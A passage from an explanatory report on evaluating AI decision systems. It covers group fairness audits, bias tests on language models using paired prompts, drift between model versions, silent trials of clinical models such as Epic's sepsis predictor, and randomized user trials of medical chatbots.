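because all of the missed cases might belong to that group. Walston and colleagues apply this to a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84%. If women make up 47% of the patients, the product could be finding only 66% of the sick women. For a group that makes up 14%, the lower limit is zero. These are worst cases and not estimates, but a buyer who sees only the overall figure cannot exclude them.

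Publishing results by group would not always be enough. Walston and colleagues also looked at 21 datasets for testing tuberculosis software, and judged 14 of them too small to compare men and women reliably. They calculated that a test in which 10% of patients have the disease needs about 1,400 patients of each sex to estimate a sensitivity of 90% precisely. Comparisons by race will usually need data from many hospitals, because most datasets split roughly in half by sex but have fewer patients from some racial groups.

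### Hiring tools that pass on average

Combining data gives a larger sample but can hide bias. Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants by how they play short online games. For each position, the company trained a model to distinguish the employer's current staff in that role from other players. The researchers obtained records from 2018 to 2022 of about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company could not edit or block the research.

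Taken together, the results met the four-fifths rule. The software recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest impact ratio was 0.90. The company had also reported aggregate results in its earlier research and found no problem.

But American guidance assesses discrimination job by job, and no applicant applies to all 1,746 positions. When Bommasani and colleagues calculated the ratio for each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants, respectively. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as each position's most selected group, it would have recommended about 11,500 more applications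 from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants.

Averaging across jobs hides differences in how a model treats a group when those differences run in opposite directions. In an interview for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), co-author Sarah Bana describes a model that favours one group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. If the model recommends 70% of the group for warehouse jobs and 30% for finance jobs, and 50% of everyone else for each, the averages are identical when both jobs have equal numbers of applicants from each group.

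Some of the hundreds of positions tested would fail by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings to 5%. Without it, 17.6% of positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants instead of 10.6%. They also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. About 60% of applicants had not stated it, so the study probably misses some affected positions. Adverse impact is a reason to ask the employer for a justification, but it does not prove that the model made mistakes. The study has no data on performance, so it cannot show whether the rejected applicants would have done the job well.

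The researchers also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. They found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent some 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. The comparison is imperfect because the invented applicants sought only entry-level jobs and some of those firms may also have used algorithms. Still, it suggests that relying on a single vendor can shut the same people out repeatedly.

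### Comparison with the present process

An unequal model may still be an improvement on what people do now. The office can find out by having caseworkers choose which files they would investigate from the same random sample, without seeing the model's flags. Suppose the caseworkers produce these results:

| | Caseworkers, group A | Model, group A | Caseworkers, group B | Model, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
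| Errors found | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Honest applicants investigated | 135 of 900 | 90 of 900 | 200 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| False discovery rate | 77% | 53% | 67% | 33% |

The gap in false discovery rates between the two groups is 10 points for the caseworkers and 20 for the model. An auditor who looked only at gaps would recommend keeping the caseworkers, although the model treats honest applicants in both groups better and finds more errors. A model can also narrow a gap by making more mistakes about the group that used to do better. The report should give each group's figures under both processes.

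### Auditing from the outside

Regulators and customers often cannot look inside a model, so they rely on black-box auditing, which means sending the model cases and recording its answers. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, describe two common approaches. One is to build a copy of the model from its answers and study the copy, which may expose the owner's trade secrets. The other is to estimate the gap between groups directly, which takes many cases and does not show where the bias arises. Their own method chooses cases step by step to compare groups without reconstructing the model.

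A model's owner who recognises the audit could change the model's answers to hide a disparity. An auditor can make the audit harder to recognise by using an ordinary customer account and mixing the test cases with normal traffic.

The test cases also need to resemble the cases the model will handle in use. If they do not, an audit can overstate or understate a disparity, as *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out. Suppose a model wrongly flags 25% of self-employed people in group B, but only 5% of employees in group B and 5% of everyone in group A. If half of the test cases in each group are self-employed, the gap in false positive rates is ten percentage points. If only a tenth of real applicants in each group are self-employed, the gap in use is two points. The paper proposes pooling cases from several organisations, such as hospitals or employers, to get a better mix,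 but a participant with a stake in the result might submit misleading data. The standard defence, discarding contributions that look unusual, can also remove honest data about unusual populations.

### Paired prompts

Auditors can run an experiment on language models that is rarely possible with people. They write a realistic case, make copies that differ in one trait, such as the patient's race or the applicant's name, and compare the answers. *What's in a Name?* (2024), an early example, asked GPT-4, among other things, what first offer to make for a bicycle, a car or a house, varying the seller's name. The method is inexpensive, and the paper recommends it as a routine check before release.

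*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recommends using several names per group, because one name may have associations of its own. In that study, the only apparent pattern came from a single name. The study also treats the case, not the individual answer, as the unit of analysis, because even a thousand answers about one patient are poor evidence about patients in general. Auditors should also report the noise floor, which is how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same, and the smallest effect the test could have detected. No racial or sex difference in the four open models tested survived correction for multiple tests, but six cases are too few to rule out a modest bias.

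Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, found a consistent difference. They made versions of 120 real emergency-department cases that differed only in the word giving the patient's race. Five models assigned each version an urgency level from 1 to 5. Changing "White" to "Black" changed the level in 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons, depending on the model.

Part of that is noise, because the models' answers vary from run to run. But noise should move patients up and down equally often, and these changes mostly went one way. Llama gave the Black version more urgent care 99 times and the White version 11 times. For Phi-4, which had the fewest changes, the counts were 63 and 26. The net shift was about 3% to 7% of comparisons. Wang and colleagues argue that this is harmful even though it brings Black patients faster care, because emergency staff are limited and urgency should depend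 on the illness.

The models were about equally accurate for both groups, so they would have passed an audit of error rates. Reading their explanations would not have helped either, because when two of the models had to give reasons, none of the 1,983 explanations for differing decisions mentioned race.

Wang and colleagues found a racial gap even when models worked as a team, a setup that some developers hope will let models correct one another. They had five copies of each model discuss a case before a final step combined their answers, and tried four arrangements that differed in which copies could read which answers. The average gap favoured Black patients in all 20 combinations of model and arrangement. Removing every mention of race before the final step barely changed the gap, because the patient's race had already influenced the copies' urgency levels and test orders. Telling the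 final step to be fair made little difference, and telling every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

The gap shrank by 67% to 94% when each copy saw a different version of the patient and all could read one another's answers. Removing race from the case at the start eliminated the gap by design and left accuracy about the same. This seems the obvious first remedy where race has no medical relevance, although a real patient's notes may contain other clues. The evidence comes from one source of cases, and the study reports no significance tests, but the gap favoured Black patients in 57 of the 60 team runs and was exactly zero in the other three. Auditors should run each version of a case through the whole system and compare the final decisions, since testing the component models separately can miss the effects of their interaction.

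The format of the question also affects the result. Rozado (2026) describes an experiment in which language models more often chose the candidate with a female name when comparing two equally qualified people, but came closer to parity when rating one résumé at a time. An employer that ranks candidates should therefore test rankings. A model that passes a fairness test may not stay fair. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) reports that models treated matched mortgage applications alike but still carried racial associations in their internal calculations. Those associations might affect decisions if the model or its instructions change.

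Paired prompts cannot replace a comparison of groups, because they test only whether changing a trait changes the answer. The biased American health-care algorithm would have passed a paired test on race, because it did not use race. A model can also select groups at equal rates and still answer paired prompts differently. An organisation that uses a language model to make decisions about people should run both tests.

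### The report and its expiry date

The full table of counts for every group is the most useful thing an audit report can contain, because readers can use it to calculate whichever measure they care about. The report should also state the threshold, the measures chosen in advance, the intervals, which groups were too small to judge, and how well the current process performs. It should include the date and the exact version of the model, since the result may not apply to the next version.

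*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how long audit results last. Language models from five companies read a pitch for a start-up, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the audit three times, in September 2025, a year later and five weeks after that, with 248,400 queries in total.

Of the four models in the first round, only GPT-4.1 was still available by the same route and under the same name a year later. Facchini sent it identical prompts. Its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000 per founder, and an advantage for French names over White American ones had disappeared. Across the nine effects in the audit, the overall pattern changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), although no single change was significant under the strictest test,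 which allows for the small number of names. The model gave nearly the same results when Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, so random variation probably does not explain the whole shift. But this is only one model, and the 2025 records do not include the provider's confirmation of which version produced the responses.

The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs, across every company's models, but it could take a different form in newer models. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. In its successor, the gap in funding decisions was 33 points and the gap in amounts only about €9,000. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk. University is not a protected trait, and Facchini does not claim that the preference is unfair. Facchini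 used the preference as a large, measurable effect for testing whether audits stay valid.

Customers may get little warning of such changes. The companies' stated notice periods for withdrawing a standard model ranged from none to six months, and in both cases where Facchini could compare the stated notice with the actual notice, the company gave three months instead of six. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for one Gemini model to its successor and announced this in its change log, but not in the model's responses. By comparison, an audit under New York City's law can serve as evidence for up to a year.

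Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes, rather than on a fixed schedule, and recording the model version with every response. Some changes go unannounced, so an organisation could also run the same few hundred test cases every week. A sudden shift in the answers would be a reason to repeat the full audit, though a test of that size would detect only large changes. Organisations that run an open model on their own computers can decide for themselves when to replace it.

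## Running the system silently on live data

A fairness audit usually relies on stored records, which staff have had time to complete and correct. A model in daily use has only the data available when someone needs an answer. A silent trial runs the model on live cases without showing its outputs to decision-makers, to find out how much this difference affects its performance. Each organisation needs its own trial, because good results elsewhere are weak evidence that a model will work locally, even if hundreds of other organisations already use it.

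### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies records software to more than half of American hospitals, offers a model that updates patients' sepsis scores every 15 minutes. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the first version using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outside researchers had tested it adequately.

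In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at their own hospital. They counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert, which gives these results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of stays with sepsis, although it produced alerts for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

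University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and billing practices differ between hospitals. It also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the official American ones and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

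Even the 843 correct alerts overstate the model's usefulness, because in 660 of those stays the patient got antibiotics in time anyway. The other 183 patients were treated late, which is one for every 38 alerts. Epic replied that each health system has to choose a threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is true, but with an AUROC of 0.63, no threshold balances the two well.

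A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults looked at timing. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that some of the model's information, such as the treatments a patient is getting, becomes available only when clinicians already suspect sepsis, so a warning based on it comes too late to help. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) puts the model's published AUROCs at 0.47 to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

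Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a different type of model, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the first version. These figures come from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, who tested version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. Version 1 ran silently in the background for comparison, and version 2 did better at every site. Its performance still depended heavily on the site:

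| Site | AUROC | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and probably far fewer. The last column covers patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores that early, so the researchers excluded these patients. Counting them as missed lowers Michigan's 60% to about 42%.

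### Clearance by a regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most medical AI products because they are "substantially equivalent" to an existing device, which does not require a new clinical trial, so a hospital cannot assume that the regulator has checked whether a product helps patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They followed trial registration numbers on the FDA's summary pages to the public trial register, ran automated searches for publications, and extracted the details of each trial by hand.

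Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a registered trial and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for such outcomes.

The count of three is best read as a minimum. The FDA's summary page would not list a trial that began after clearance, and the automated search could easily miss it. The count also excludes manufacturers' unpublished studies and trials that measured deaths only as a secondary outcome. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not examine devices without AI, so the problem may extend to medical device testing in general. Still, a hospital could not treat clearance as evidence of benefit unless the true number were many times higher.

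### Setting up the trial

The first step is to connect the model to the live data feed. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes how Stanford's hospital did this for twelve models that predict whether a blood test will come back abnormal, to help avoid unnecessary tests. The researchers had trained the models on a research database, which holds copies of patient records that have been converted several times. The live records use different names and formats, so the team had to match each field in one system to its counterpart in the other. When a doctor signed an order for a blood test, the record system sent a request to the model, which fetched the patient's current data and made its prediction.

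Next, the organisation freezes the model. It records the exact version, the threshold and the software that prepares the data, and changes none of them while the trial runs. Otherwise the results would mix two systems and wouldn't show how either performs. If a language model runs on a supplier's computers, the organisation may be unable to guarantee that nothing changes.

The outputs then go to a separate store that decision-makers cannot open. At Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions of heart patients over six months. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them (*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, 2026).

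Hiding a system's outputs from clinicians protects patients and also keeps the outputs from influencing the data used to judge them. In the test of Epic's second version, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a culture, to look for an infection, and antibiotics. Clinicians could see the alerts, so an alert may have prompted those orders and then been counted as correct because of them. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring. They write that running both versions silently would have been ideal, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A silent trial is much easier to run before anyone relies on the system.

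The last part of the set-up is collecting outcomes. At Stanford, a program regularly went back to each stored prediction and looked up the result once it was available. For a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, the result isn't known until at least 30 days after discharge. The trial also needs enough people with the condition. If a model catches 60% of cases, a hospital needs about 92 cases to estimate that share to within ten percentage points. About 3.3% of the encounters in Wong and colleagues' study involved sepsis, so finding 92 cases would take about 2,800 encounters. Finding 92 cases in a group that makes up 5% of patients and has the same rate of sepsis would take about 56,000 encounters across all patients. A small hospital may therefore have to combine its results with those of other hospitals to get equally precise estimates for minority groups.

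### Live results against laboratory results

All twelve Stanford models did worse live than on stored data. Over five weeks in early 2023, their AUROCs were 0.01 to 0.08 lower, and about 0.05 lower on average. The sodium model's AUROC, for example, fell from 0.79 to 0.71. Corbin and colleagues suggest that the patients may have changed, that fields were matched imperfectly, and that some data in the research database weren't yet available when the model needed them.

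A silent trial is best suited to finding missing and late data, so it should log which fields were empty at each prediction and how long the data took to arrive. The Stanford models did better when more fields were filled, and Corbin and colleagues suggest withholding predictions when too many are empty. The organisation would then have to check whether some groups go without predictions more often than others.

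The base rate can also change. When a team silently ran a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will get worse, 10.1% of the live X-ray examinations came from patients who did, compared with 20.3% in the stored test set (*An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, 2021). When the base rate drops this much, a larger share of the model's flags will be wrong.

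A silent trial also lets the organisation count alerts before they interrupt anybody. If the system sends an alert every 15 minutes, a patient whose sepsis score stays above the threshold for a full day would trigger 96. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours after each one would cut that to three, but wouldn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. With the second version of Epic's sepsis model, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours.

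### A kidney model in Toronto

A silent trial can reveal that a model has failed completely. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model estimates from ultrasound images whether an infant with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Most of these infants recover without treatment, but finding out which ones need surgery can take years of scans and painful tests. The team had trained the model on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children, and its AUROC on held-out scans was 0.90.

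From August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded the model's predictions for new patients while the clinical team treated them as usual. On these 523 scans, the model's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

The researchers suspected three causes: the new patients were younger, more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and the images looked different. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The cause turned out to be mostly the file format, which was JPEG for the training images and PNG for the new ones. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before passing them to the model, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

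By then, the researchers had used the scans from the silent trial to fix the model, so they could no longer test it fairly on those scans. They added the scans to the training data and ran a second silent trial on 711 new ones, where the model's AUROC was 0.91. Any organisation that changes its model after a silent trial should test it again on new cases.

The second trial also checked the model's performance by subgroup. The model caught at least 95% of surgical cases in every group that had any, which Kwong and colleagues take as support for its safety. But the 100% figure for girls comes from six scans, so it is compatible with a true rate as low as 61%. The paper also reports specificity above 50% in every group, although its table gives 48% for children with swelling on the left side.

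### The threshold and the decision

The team in Toronto used stored data to choose a threshold meant to catch 90% of surgical cases. In the second silent trial it caught 97%, but it also flagged 46% of the scans of kidneys that did not need surgery. That is about four false flags for every correct one, despite the AUROC of 0.91. An organisation can use silent results like these to choose a threshold that suits its patients and the number of flags its staff can handle. It should then check the threshold on later cases, because a threshold usually looks best on the data used to choose it.

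The organisation also needs to compare the results with current practice. For each case, it can compare when the model first raised an alert with when staff first acted. Depending on the site, alerts from the second version of Epic's model typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used for suspected sepsis), among the patients it correctly flagged. A welfare office could compare the model with its caseworkers as in a fairness audit, but on new applications. It can check these without consequences for the applicants, as Amsterdam did when it re-investigated applications.

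Corbin and colleagues recommend basing the final decision to deploy on the silent results rather than the laboratory results. As with a fairness audit, managers should write down the conditions beforehand, such as a minimum share of cases caught, a maximum number of alerts per shift and a largest acceptable gap between groups. If the model fails, the organisation can repair it and run another silent trial, or abandon it.

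Passing a silent trial doesn't show how people will react to the model. It also can't show whether patients do better, since nobody acts on the outputs. The sepsis model could give a warning seven hours early without saving anyone if no nurse is free to respond.

### A practice without common rules

Hospitals have run silent trials for years without agreeing on how to run them or what to call them. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026) searched three databases for work published between 2015 and 2025. Of 891 articles, 75 met its criteria. These differed widely in their terms, their reasons for running the trial and what they reported. Most gave technical measures such as the AUROC. Far fewer described checking the system's outputs against what clinicians on site had established, and the checks varied in thoroughness. The articles also included relatively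 little on how people would work with the system or on involving those with a stake in it.

A silent trial is a good opportunity for that work, even though clinicians can't see the outputs. In Toronto, the researchers gave families a questionnaire after their visits. Of the 44 who replied, 77% said they most wanted to know whether their child would need surgery, which is the question the model addresses. About two thirds supported using AI in their care. The rest worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it. The team used the answers to decide what to explain to families.

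An international group called CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, is writing guidance on silent trials. In its founding commentary in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals use these trials too rarely and too narrowly. They want the trials to cover data security, the choice of thresholds, the fit with daily work, fairness among local patients and patient engagement, as well as accuracy. In February 2026 there were still no formal guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). McCradden, who leads the project, would like silent trials to become mandatory.

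A requirement to run silent trials would burden small hospitals most. Stanford spent less than $300 on cloud computing for its five-week trial, but it also needed engineers, data scientists, security staff and people who knew the record system. The requirement would be more realistic if guidance allowed several hospitals to share such a team.

### Consent

A silent trial uses the records of people who may not know about it. In the study of Epic's second version, ethics boards approved the research and waived consent because the risk to patients was minimal. Stanford treated its use of live data as quality improvement, which is part of running the hospital. In Toronto, the silent trial is the middle stage of a research pathway, between developing a model and testing it in patient care. *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning* (McCradden and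 Anderson, 2022) sets out the ethical basis for that pathway.

The practical case for waiving consent is strong. The outputs don't affect anyone's treatment, and asking every emergency patient for consent would be nearly impossible. Asking could also distort the results, because if one group refuses more often, the trial is less able to show whether the model fails that group.

But privacy remains a concern even when the medical risk is low. *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* (2026), a study that includes a literature review, reports that patients are often unaware of how others may use their data, and that new uses can go beyond what they agreed to. It also describes Müller's argument against a civic duty to share health data. Müller argues that the duty to rescue someone in immediate danger does not apply, because sharing data involves no such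 direct obligation to another person.

*AI-Enhanced Healthcare* (2024) argues that formal evaluation deserves more attention than consent, since hospitals could use a signed form to blame patients for defective care. That seems right about systems already in use, and it is also a reason to run silent trials, because without one, the system is first tested on patients whose care it affects. This doesn't justify keeping the trial secret. A hospital can put up a notice, let people opt out, keep the data on its own network as Stanford did, and promise not to use the data for other products without a new review.

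### When a hidden output points to a danger

A silent model may give a very high sepsis score to a patient in whom staff have noticed nothing wrong. The patient may die if the researchers say nothing, but if they warn staff every time, the trial is no longer silent and clinicians will be acting on a model that nobody has shown to work.

Over the ten and a half months of the Michigan study, the first Epic model flagged about 150 stays a week, of which about four involved sepsis that clinicians treated late. Reporting every flag to the ward would have sent staff to about 150 patients a week to help four. The extra tests and antibiotics could have harmed some of the others, but four patients a week is too many to dismiss.

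The main argument for running a model silently is that patients get the same care as they would without the trial. This argument weakens as evidence for the model accumulates. *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty* (2018), on the use of AI to prevent suicide, suggests that if a model's predictions are reliable and valid, a high score may count as a foreseeable risk, which calls for steps to keep the patient safe. By that reasoning, the duty to act on a score is small while the model is untested and grows as its predictions prove right over months.

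The organisation should therefore decide how to handle warnings before the trial starts. One option is to let nobody look at individual outputs until the cases are closed, so that no researcher sees a warning while there is still time to act on it. This prevents the warnings from affecting the trial's results, but no patient benefits from them. Another option is to have a clinician from outside the treating team review the few highest scores each day. The reviewer would contact the ward only if the record itself shows an emergency, such as a dangerous blood result that no one has opened. The researchers would then note each intervention and analyse those cases separately, because the warning may have changed the outcome.

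For a model that looks for fast-moving, fatal conditions, the second option seems better if the hospital can spare the reviewer. An independent group should also check the results on set dates and have the power to end the silent phase early if the model is clearly finding patients whom staff miss. Some findings can be acted on without this procedure. For example, if the trial shows that one ward is regularly slow to start treatment at night, managers can fix the staffing at once without revealing any scores.

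## Testing with the people who will use it

A silent trial shows what a model outputs on live cases, but nobody has to understand those outputs or act on them. In a user trial, intended users try to complete a task with the system, and researchers measure how well they do. Such trials matter most for systems that members of the public use alone, because no nurse or caseworker is there to catch a mistake.

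### Designing the trial

Suppose the welfare office plans to offer applicants a chatbot to answer questions about the application form. Even if experts judge its answers correct, an applicant might ask the wrong question or misread an answer. So the office needs to know whether applicants with the chatbot fill in the form better than applicants without it.

The participants should resemble real applicants, including people who read slowly or rarely use a computer. Office staff would be easier to recruit, but they already know which facts matter. The tasks shouldn't reveal which facts those are. A realistic test case describes a household in everyday terms, includes irrelevant details, and lets participants decide what to type.

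A control group should use what applicants have now, such as the website and the telephone line. Without one, the office might find that 60% of forms are correct with the chatbot and never learn that 65% are correct without it. The office should assign the chatbot at random, because confident computer users would be more likely to choose it and might have done better anyway.

If the users are caseworkers, the office would normally assign each caseworker to one method for the whole trial, since people can't forget what a tool has taught them when they open the next file. This makes the trial less precise, because files handled by the same person tend to have similar results. With $N$ files in total, $m$ per caseworker and a correlation of $\rho$ between files from the same caseworker, the trial is worth only

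$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent files. For 100 caseworkers with 90 files each, a correlation of just 0.01 reduces 9,000 files to about 4,800.

Before the trial, the office should publicly register its main outcome and analysis plan. Otherwise it could measure ten things and report only the one that improved. The outcome should reflect the work of the person and the system together, such as the share of forms without a serious error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 45% in one group and 55% in the other, the office would need about 390 people in each group. Choosing an outcome is harder in medicine. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that researchers have to balance outcomes they can clearly attribute to the model against outcomes that matter more, such as deaths, which have many other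 causes.

The office should also keep transcripts of the conversations, with participants' consent. If participants do badly, the transcripts can show whether they left out a fact, got bad advice from the chatbot, or ignored good advice.

### The Oxford trial of medical chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Oxford trial that used this design to test whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem. The trial had 1,298 participants in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right response, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

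The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the health service's website. Everyone then chose a response and named the medical conditions behind that choice. Each group completed 600 scenarios, with no more than two per person.

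When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively. The control group chose the right response about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

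The models' knowledge got lost in two places:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

With GPT-4o, 29 percentage points were lost because no relevant condition came up in the conversation, and at least another 31 because one did come up but participants left it out of their answers.

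To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the opening message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants supplied more of it later. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

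*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests of medical chatbots begin too late, after someone has already put the patient's problem into words. Doctors do this by asking questions. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random. Some participants coped well. In one conversation, the model misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, but the user corrected it and reached the right answer.

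The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models alone and the participants. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, and wrong conditions were not penalised, which favours long lists. But this would not explain the difference between participants with and without chatbots, because both groups answered the same questions in the same way. The participants were also not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them better or be too frightened to think clearly.

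The GPT-4o group did no better than the control group but was more willing to recommend chatbots for medical questions. An organisation that measured only satisfaction would have missed the lack of improvement.

Participants used these 2024 models between August and October of that year. Companies have released much stronger models since, so the percentages are poor evidence of how people would do with a current chatbot. But more medical knowledge alone would not help much, because the tested models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. A newer model would have to get the missing facts from people and make its advice easier to follow.

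### Simulated users

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers often use cheaper substitutes. Bean and colleagues tested two of them. One was MedQA, a standard set of medical licensing exam questions, from which they took 236 about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly reached the 60% pass mark, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time.

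The other substitute was a simulated patient. The researchers told GPT-4o to play someone without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, in 300 conversations altogether. The simulated patients did considerably better than real people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right response in 57.3%.

The simulation was too optimistic, and developers could not correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because it did not reliably show which scenarios people would find difficult. Simulated and real success rates were unrelated for naming conditions and only weakly related for choosing a response. The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one, whereas real people's choices varied.

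A newer model with better instructions might imitate patients more faithfully, but developers would have to check this against real people. Simulated users are still useful for finding obvious faults, such as a chatbot never asking questions, before a trial.

### Newer chatbots and real patients

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), by Google researchers, suggests that chatbots can help more if they lead the conversation. Between November 2025 and May 2026, 802 American adults each used one version of a chatbot in a health app to prepare for a doctor's appointment. All versions ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The control version had only brief instructions, while two others followed a set procedure in which they asked about the person's situation, explained what would probably happen at the visit, and helped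 to draw up a list of questions.

Of the people who used a structured version and answered the survey, 73.8% felt prepared for their visit and 81.4% felt confident that they knew what to ask, compared with 57.0% and 67.1% in the control group. Doctors who did not know which version they were reading rated 67.2% of the structured conversations as comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the others, and found both types similarly safe.

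The doctors' ratings did not correlate significantly with the participants' own, so testers should collect both. Of the 5,960 people the researchers randomly assigned to a version, only 1,656 began, and the control group gave only 79 survey responses. Those who stayed may have been the ones who liked the chatbot. Because everybody used a chatbot, Tan and colleagues could show that good instructions help, but not that a chatbot is better than a sheet of paper.

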